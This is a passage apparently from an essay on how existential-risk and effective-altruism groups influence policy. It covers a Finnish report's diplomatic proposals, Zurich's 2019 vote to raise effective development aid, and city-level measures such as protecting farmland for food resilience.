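
These events are poor evidence that the Finnish report had an effect, because all three ideas had other supporters. The report notes that every major study of reflecting sunlight had asked for more research and, where appropriate, governance. The UN Secretary-General's office had considered a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013. Covid-19 then gave governments a much stronger reason to rehearse for pandemics than any workshop could.

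A small state can write the first draft of an agreement and chair the talks, but large states can still refuse whatever would restrict them. Switzerland could put the subject before every government without anyone's permission, but the UN Environment Assembly works by consensus, and the United States and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that resisted in 2019. The Netherlands and Jamaica had an easier task because the declaration asked governments for very little.

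Farquhar and colleagues thought their ideas for raising attention could achieve nothing tangible even if governments carried out every one, and that too many reports end up "gathering dust in cabinets". They also warned that diplomacy is slow. A treaty protocol against blinding laser weapons, whose early champions included Sweden and Switzerland, took 12 years from its first proposal in 1986 to its entry into force, even though it was a narrow measure against a weapon that few armies wanted.

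The pandemic proposal probably suited Finland best. The report suggested that a core group of willing states could work on engineered pandemics alongside the official bodies and report back to them, avoiding years of treaty negotiations. Joint planning reveals each country's weaknesses, so it works best among governments that trust each other. Finland and its Nordic neighbours already plan for emergencies together, and could have started without waiting for the UN.

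Finland's foreign ministry provided money, rooms, advice and contacts, which is more than most existential-risk groups get from a government. But the report doesn't name a Finnish official who would take its proposals forward, or give a date. A ministry commitment to convene one exercise would have been more modest than a report with three global recommendations, but it would have been much easier to check whether it was carried out.

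### Zurich's vote on development aid

Existential-risk groups rarely work on city policy, but the wider effective altruism movement has had one clear success at the city level, on global poverty. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Switzerland, launched a ballot initiative asking Zurich to spend 1% of its budget on effective development aid. City politicians negotiated a smaller counterproposal that the foundation supported, and about 70% of voters approved it in November 2019.

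The vote raised Zurich's aid budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. It also told the city to take account of scientific research on how effective and cost-effective aid programmes are. The foundation put its cash costs at about $25,000 and the value of its staff's time at about $190,000. If the extra money would not otherwise have been spent on aid, each dollar of cost added about

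5,000,000 / 215,000 ≈ $23

to the aid budget every year. The calculation gives the foundation credit for the whole increase, although the city's politicians shaped the final text and might have raised aid somewhat without it. It also says nothing about how much good each extra dollar did. Even so, an official vote and a line in the city's budget make stronger evidence than anything in the Argentine or Finnish cases.

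Swiss law gave the foundation an unusual advantage, because it could put a proposal to Zurich's voters with a few thousand signatures, without first persuading a minister. The group also targeted the city's own spending, which the city fully controls, and accepted a smaller sum in return for a much better chance of winning.

Among efforts on catastrophic risk, the nearest parallel to Zurich's vote is mostly symbolic. Hundreds of cities, including Paris and Washington, have endorsed an appeal, organised by the disarmament campaign ICAN, for their national governments to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. These endorsements add political pressure, but the cities have no power to remove the weapons, whereas Zurich's vote moved money that the city controlled.

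A city could do more about food. Boyd and Wilson estimated that gardens and other green space inside Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 90,000 people, could feed roughly a fifth of its population if trade collapsed. Farmland just outside the city would have to supply most of the rest. The council has a say in whether housing is built on that farmland, though it can't prevent a war that would cut off trade. A group with members in the city could ask the council to protect some of the land, then use a map to check whether it had.
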